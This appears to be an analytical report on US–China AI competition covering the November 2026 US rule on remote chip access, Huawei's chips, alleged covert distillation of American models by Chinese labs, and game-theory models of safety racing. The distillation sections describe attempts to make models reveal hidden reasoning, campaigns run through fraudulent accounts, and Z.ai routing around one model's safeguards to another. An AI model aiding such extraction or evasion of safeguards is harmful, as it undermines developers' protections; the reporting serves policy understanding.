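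Chip smuggling is a separate problem from renting computing power, but the same companies can be involved in both. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the new rule amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, a China official in the Biden White House, thinks this controversy drove the rule.

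### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS issued the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had both directed the work on the rule and written it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

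The main provision controls the service by controlling the chips. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre where certain companies can use, or will be able to use, over 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The data centre can be in any foreign country. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved.

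Several details make the provision harder to avoid:

- BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if only a digital network connects them.
- A supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator won't tell, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping.
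- The limit also applies to chips already in place. An operator that starts giving Chinese customers more than the limit needs a licence, even if it did not import the chips itself.
- Using a middleman does not help. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer elsewhere that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

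Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to BIS guidance of 1 December reported by the American broadcaster VOA. BIS will decide case by case, so how strict the rule is in practice depends on decisions it has yet to make. The rule exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could presumably still rent chips abroad to choose videos for its users, though Katten warns that the rule's preamble appears to give such arrangements only 90 days.

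BIS also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers smuggling more likely there. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their imports. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

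The most disputed part of the rule is BIS's claim that its 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS encourages operators who broke that rule to report themselves. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia had told operators earlier in November to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, which looks like an attempt to stay under the same threshold. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for everything in the new rule. BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. An operator accused of breaking the 2023 rule could reasonably argue in court that nobody knew about this requirement.

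The rule also leaves Chinese companies some ways to rent chips. National Law Review concludes that the new provision does not cover those renting in American data centres, because the chips there have not left the country. A company might also rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. That would be of little use for pre-training, because chips working on one run exchange data constantly and BIS would probably treat the sites as linked. It would suit agents better, since thousands of them can work on separate tasks without exchanging data.

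### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the product is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, and an operator therefore exceeds the limit with its 758th H100. This is where the widely reported figure of about 750 chips comes from. VOA's figure of about 330 refers to the newer B200. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for several products:

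| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is small for a training cluster. On the assumptions used earlier, 758 H100s are about 3.5% of what a developer would need to train a model on GPT-5's scale in 90 days, so the run would take seven years on those chips alone. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would take a little over seven months. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times. The limit therefore rules out pre-training a frontier model on rented chips, but it leaves enough computing power for smaller models, some post-training and a modest agent service.

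The AI Diffusion Rule would have been looser on this point, allowing a customer to buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, which the Biden White House equated to about 1,700 chips. The comparison is inexact because the older limit covered what a customer could buy each year, while the new one covers the access that Chinese companies have at any time.

### Effects so far

New supply suffered first. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Reuters and the Financial Times, says that Nvidia told partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Asian data centres have begun seeking American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries the Reuters report.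 The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour. Lower Chinese demand might explain this, but a price change over one month could have other causes.

Moonshot appears to be the most exposed of the startups. It has released major models about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. One unnamed person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to 12 months or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then slip to the middle of 2027, but a complete loss of access may not happen. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the same limit applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre. At the November price, renting B300s up to the limit costs about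 $14 million a year, so even spread over five years, the deal would have paid for about twice what the rule allows without a licence.

A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. A developer's best model falls a month further behind for each month without a new release, which adds an average of three months to the lag over a six-month cycle and six months over a 12-month cycle. Doubling the interval from six months to 12 would therefore put Moonshot three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each release.

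The cause of Z.ai's delay is harder to identify. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November and missed that date. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, and existing operators could still serve Chinese customers, so the rule can hardly be the main cause of the delay so far. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better American defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times as large.

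A developer's exposure depends on where it gets its chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with Huawei to build systems on its chips. Alibaba may have as much to lose as Moonshot, but its chip unit and other businesses give it far more to fall back on.

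### How far Huawei's chips can substitute

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Developers who want to switch have to adapt their software and then find enough chips. Triolo says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. American controls on chipmaking tools are partly responsible, because they restrict what Chinese factories can make as well as what Chinese companies can buy.

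The chips' reliability may be as important as their quantity. During pre-training, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Running a finished model is less demanding, because each request needs only a small group of chips and a fault affects only the requests on that group. Huawei's chips are therefore likely to replace Nvidia's for running agents sooner than for training flagship models.

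Washington has also tried to limit the use of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using the chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. The warning could discourage foreign buyers, but Huawei has a large home market, and the new rule brings it more customers.

### Whether controls preserve a lead or hasten self-sufficiency

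The behaviour of Chinese companies is some of the best evidence that the controls matter. Moonshot and Alibaba paid for Nvidia chips abroad rather than rely on domestic ones, which suggests that they considered the domestic supply too small or the chips too weak. Chan expects the performance gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Clark has an interest in this argument because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours strict controls, but Epoch's compute figures are consistent with it.

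Critics of the controls argue that China has kept up despite them. An essay in the Cairo Review cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which appeared more than two years after the first controls, and Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. It puts the cost to chip and equipment companies, many of them American or allied, at hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves them less to spend on research. It also argues that the controls spread a belief that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, and so made conflict more likely over Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

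The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks, because Chinese companies could rent American chips throughout this period. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* also mentions research into whether the two companies had already obtained restricted Blackwell chips. Their models show that the controls up to 2026 did not keep China far behind, but they don't show what Chinese developers could do without foreign compute. The November 2026 rule is too recent to provide evidence on this.

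The argument about self-sufficiency is stronger. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave that industry customers. A developer with easy access to Nvidia's chips has little reason to spend months adapting its software to Huawei's. Once it loses that access, it has to adapt, and the faults it finds help Huawei improve the next version. Chan thinks that developers who have already switched will have a head start, and that the shift could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time.

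Both sides may therefore be right, over different periods. Controls probably delay Chinese developers by months now and reduce US leverage later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how soon the most important advances come. If AI starts to speed up its own development within a few years, a lead in 2027 could be very valuable, and it would matter less that China made good training chips in 2032. If progress is slower, the United States may have given up a large market and created a rival supplier for a temporary gain. Whether a developer would use any of a longer lead to work on safety is a separate question.

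Changes in American policy have weakened the case for controls as Washington has applied them. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it banned the H20, opened the way for the stronger H200, and then restricted remote access to chips of the same class. These reversals can give Chinese companies a reason to switch to Huawei, because American supply is unreliable, while still letting them get enough American chips to remain competitive. A steadier policy in either direction would have avoided one of those outcomes. Chan proposes judging the controls by how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Poor results through 2027 would support the controls, while a frontier-class model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips would be strong evidence that they had stopped working.

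### Beijing's threatened countermeasures

China's Foreign Ministry condemned the rule the day after BIS announced it, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. He also said the rule violated understandings between the two governments and promised "necessary measures", which he did not specify in the remarks VOA quoted.

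China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals, including rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motor magnets and many other products. By May 2025, China had responded to American controls with bans on some critical minerals and rare earths, and The Cairo Review predicted that this would stop production at some electric car makers. Minerals are a good weapon for forcing a quick concession because a magnet shortage affects a car factory within weeks, whereas a chip control may take a year to affect a rival's AI models.

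The threat to restrict minerals has the same weakness as the American controls, because each time Beijing cuts off supplies, other countries have more reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. The Cairo Review's essay treats rebuilding those supply chains as a long and expensive task, but China still has some reason to threaten cutoffs more often than it imposes them. The tariff truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before the deadline for existing data centres, so Beijing may have to decide how to respond before it knows how many licences BIS will grant.

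## Distillation of American models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one. American companies routinely do this with their own models. A developer that is short of chips can use another company's model in this way to reduce the computing power it needs. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House accused Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models on a very large scale. There is good evidence that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, but much less evidence about how far this explains their progress.

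### How distillation works

Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces distillation to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small model could learn from the labels a larger model gave to data. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face used distillation to make DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than Google's BERT language model and kept 97% of its performance.

With current models, distillation is often a way of producing training data, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. A developer that wanted a better coding model might go about it like this:

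1. It chooses the prompts, for example 20,000 bug reports with the faulty code attached.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if the model shows it.
3. It filters the answers. Code is convenient here, because a program can run each fix and discard the ones that fail the tests.
4. It trains the weaker model on the prompts and answers that remain.

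In the last step, the weaker model gives a probability to each token of a saved answer, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. A token to which the weaker model gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one at 90% adds only 0.1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write what the stronger model wrote. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, describe this kind of fine-tuning as widely adopted. Their team at Alibaba Cloud used distillation to build a model with 4 billion parameters that beat several larger ones, some with 32 billion, on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

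The stronger model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude do this using a rubric. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the weaker model improves by trying the task itself instead of copying a finished answer.

Written-out reasoning is especially valuable as training data because it shows each step that led to an answer, even when the answer to a hard mathematics problem is a single number. This is why American developers now hide or summarise most of their models' reasoning.

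### What the weaker model gains

Distillation passes on particular skills. Toner says a developer can use it to speed up or skip some phases of its work, but not to steal a whole model. A thief would need the model's weights file, which probably takes up several terabytes for a leading model.

The weaker model still needs its own pre-training, because a model trained on almost no code cannot learn much from 20,000 expert bug fixes. Chan told VOA that defences against distillation will affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than the new limits on rented chips will, because the defences interfere with post-training for releases between flagships. He expects the chip limits to matter more for the large pre-training runs behind the flagships.

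Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba over three months in 2026. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text, which is an assumption, Alibaba would have collected about 300 billion tokens. That is a huge amount for post-training, but only about 1.5% of the 20 trillion tokens of training data that a Moonshot executive used as an example when he described his company's methods.

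Distillation can improve a model on tasks beyond those in the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than it attributes to the Chinese campaigns. Anthropic also found that distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the data contained little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the new model, so the developer has to build its own.

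Microsoft AI (2026) says that abilities imitated through distillation are quicker to acquire but harder to steer, and gives this as a reason for having its MAI-Thinking-1 model learn through its own training.

### Permitted and covert use

Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster, cheaper models. In October 2024 OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its own service and gave them instructions. Academics also train small models on the outputs of commercial ones, and the companies mostly accept this as long as nobody is building a competitor.

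OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for training competing systems. OpenAI told American lawmakers in February that it does not allow "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China. It uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without permission, and says these usually involve fraudulent accounts.

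Distillation is not itself illegal, and a company that breaks these terms has primarily breached a contract. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data in this way could count as improper acquisition of trade secrets. American officials often call it "theft", but in doing so they assume an answer to that legal question.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

OpenAI told lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, as Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reported. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it published much larger counts, mostly for later periods:

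| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The exchanges in the table total about 190 million, four-fifths of them from Alibaba. The table can't be used to rank the companies because the counts cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000, although Moonshot's total is nearly twice as large. Also, not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

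According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. The infrastructure work speeds up research but is not distillation.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were using Claude. This could distort tests run through Moonshot's own service, but not tests of the downloaded weights.

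Anthropic says it made these attributions with high confidence. In February it gave some of its reasons: data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity matched the company's public product plans. It also said that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check the attributions or the counts, however, because the underlying records belong to Anthropic. Anthropic also uses distillation as an argument for export controls, so it has an interest in how people interpret the figures. Toner, who does not sell AI models, thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but her testimony also draws on the American companies' disclosures.

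OpenAI made a narrower accusation on 30 September, reported the same day in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). It said it had stopped an effort that began on 1 July to make its models reveal hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, it saw up to 16,000 requests of one kind from more than 4,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI is not sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group, but it believes a core group had links to Moonshot. It does not allege that anyone broke into its systems.

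Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about a week before that peak. Anything it may have collected at the peak came too late for that release and would have been more useful for a successor.

### Did Moonshot distil Fable for Kimi K3?

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

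*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who objected that there was no evidence for the claim. Others doubted the timing, because Fable had come out only shortly before K3 and so could have influenced its post-training but hardly the long pre-training run that came first. Anthropic's September disclosures don't settle the matter. Anthropic reported that the campaigns it traced to particular Chinese laboratories targeted its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai.

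The best public clue is that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that text written by Claude got into K3's training data, but does not show which Claude model wrote it, how Moonshot obtained it or how much it improved K3. Some of the text could have come from conversations that people had posted online.

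Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said on 21 July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot says those changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. Huang was responding to online rumours, a day before the White House claim became news. His statement leaves open whether Moonshot used any outputs from American models in post-training.

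Even some of Moonshot's American competitors were cautious about attributing K3's performance to distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, criticised the release of K3 but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably trained K3 on some of Claude's outputs, but nobody has shown that those outputs came from Fable.

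### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. This evidence does not depend on the accusers' records. The Straits Times published the findings in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

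In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model.

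These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained models on the outputs of American models and written about it openly. The papers cannot confirm Anthropic's counts, and they provide little evidence about the flagship models of 2026. Reuters's examples are mostly modest projects that used OpenAI models that had been surpassed by 2026, and people running a covert campaign are unlikely to publish a paper about it.

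Eight Chinese agencies issued guidance in January that supports distillation for industrial uses, such as making a small model for a factory. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models.

At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials complained about the collection of American models' outputs. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to action against genuine theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments. This account comes from an American official. Beijing had earlier called such complaints groundless. Some Chinese developers seem less sure where the limits are. One person told Reuters that they had asked the industry regulator what kinds of use were acceptable.

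### Safeguards and the delay to GLM-5.5

American developers have made their models harder to distil. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect distillation attempts, asks some suspicious users to verify their identity and has Claude summarise its reasoning. Techzine reports that Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects an attempt.

These measures may already have helped delay a Chinese flagship model, Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Business Times reported this claim on the word of one anonymous source. It is plausible because Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, and losing American outputs would hurt post-training most. But Z.ai still released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, in the month when GLM-5.5 failed to appear, which is not quite what Chan's argument would predict.

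Safeguards at one company can also push a distiller towards another. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil cyber skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. Protection against distillation therefore depends on the least careful company with a strong enough model.

### The effect on the leader's incentives

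People disagree widely about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and Toner also doubts that it is the main one. Moonshot used little compute to train Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with either view. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell why, because the tighter safeguards and the limits on rented chips arrived within months of each other.

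Distillation hurts the leader financially, whatever the exact size of the effect. The leader pays for the failed experiments as well as the successful one, while a follower can learn from the finished result. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new capability and earns $150 million a month from it until a cheaper rival offers the same thing. It earns $1.8 billion with a 12-month lead but only $900 million with a six-month lead, which is less than it spent. Open weights make this worse because other companies can also sell the follower's model. Ball criticised K3, arguing that open-weight models reduce the return on frontier research.

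The leader can restrict access by hiding its models' reasoning, checking customers' identities or keeping its best model private. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public. A company may also keep a model private because it is dangerous, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason mattered more. Toner warns that restrictions will also affect legitimate customers and could make American companies less competitive.

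Distillation can also hold back the companies that rely on it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that ByteDance could keep closing the gap by copying Claude but would find it hard to get ahead. The Shanghai researchers similarly worried that too much distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Another report on the ban said Zhang wanted to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance can give up distillation more easily than a startup that must keep releasing models to raise money.

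Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. They generally have the Chinese developer's permission through an open licence.

### The threat of sanctions

In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounts to theft. American suppliers need a licence to sell certain goods to the foreign organisations on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department maintains. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the department referred the agency to earlier statements by Bessent and other officials and announced nothing new. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal and treat it as seriously as breaches of the chip controls.

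The US government would find it easier to punish a company than to undo the distillation. An Entity List designation could cut Moonshot off from some American suppliers, but the government already restricts its access to the most important American goods, advanced chips. Financial sanctions could do more damage by scaring off investors and foreign customers. But they might also cause trouble for American companies that pay Moonshot for Kimi, and people who have already downloaded K3's weights would still have them.

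## Models and experiments on why racers cut safety

Chip controls and defences against distillation lengthen the American lead if they work. A developer could use the extra months for safety work or use them all to go faster. Economists and philosophers study that choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of this work concerns Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

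### The leader's safety and the size of its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

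A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team has two options:

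- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it.
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ.

A rival gains by undercutting the leader's safety level s if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety is at most Δ/e, or 1 if its lead Δ is larger than e. With e = 0.5, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the maximum safety from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster at that level from 20% to 80%.

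Small cuts can add up to this result. With a lead of 0.1, a leader that took complete precautions would lose to a rival with safety just under 0.9. The leader could then win by cutting its own safety slightly, and the rival would respond in the same way. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, because the rival would have to drop to 0.1 to win and would receive no more than the 0.1 it gets by losing. Both teams end up worse off than if the leader had kept complete precautions and lost. The leader receives 0.2 instead of about 0.45, and the rival receives 0.1 instead of about 0.9. But the leader has no reason to accept losing when a tiny cut in safety would win the race.

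In this model, the lead is a fraction of the time complete precautions would add to development. Independent testers find a gap of about six months between American and Chinese models. Suppose e = 0.5. If complete precautions would add a year, a six-month lead equals 0.5, and the leader could take every precaution. If they would add three years, the same lead would allow safety of only about 0.33. Nobody has measured how much time complete precautions would add, so we cannot use the model to judge whether the current American lead is long enough.

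### More teams and more information

To work out the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which always makes the race safer. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1 and e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
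| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because the second-best team is then likely to be close behind the best. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Knowledge also makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, are safest at every level of enmity (e), because none of them learns that it is weak or that a rival is close. Whether it is better for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e.

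*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues set every firm's payoff after a disaster at zero, so a disaster hurts all firms equally. In their model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a hated rival. Someone who expects a disaster to kill billions of people would reject that assumption, and changing it can change the kind of game the firms are playing.

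### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, where a catastrophe can do more harm than winning is worth. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes complete precautions and can still win, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

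In the model, a state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, and every state loses C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the winner takes everything. Uncertainty about the technology is represented by σ. With σ = 0.1, if a state races while its rival pauses, its odds of winning rise by a factor of about 4.5, so it would win 82% of the time against an otherwise equal rival.

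These values and W = 1 give the following payoffs when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1). Each cell shows State A's payoff, then State B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). The same holds for B, so both race and get 0.28, although both would prefer to pause and get 0.50. A promise to pause doesn't help unless something punishes a state for breaking it.

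If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), the payoffs change:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| A races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. A state now does best by pausing if its rival pauses, and by racing if its rival races. Neither wants to cheat on a mutual pause, but each fears being the only one to stop. On these payoffs, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 31% likely to pause. At C = 2, that threshold rises to 79%. Inspections that reassure each state that its rival is pausing would therefore be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone would also have to penalize cheating.

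*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second argument can matter even if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose C = 1 and B sees A's choice before deciding. If B races 20% of the time after A pauses and 80% of the time after A races, A gets 0.41 on average by pausing and 0.33 by racing. The argument depends on B reacting that strongly, and the payoffs alone would not lead B to do so.

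### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the trust dilemma replaces the other dilemma at C ≈ 1.6 when the states are equal. Above C ≈ 8.9, pausing is better whatever the rival does. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the trust dilemma begins at C ≈ 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has about the same effect, because cutting corners then matters less to who wins.

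A lead affects the two states differently. If one state leads by 0.2, with W and σ as before, it does best to pause at any C above about 1.4, because it would still win 62% of the time against a follower that races. The follower would join a pause only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races, even if both states agree about the danger.

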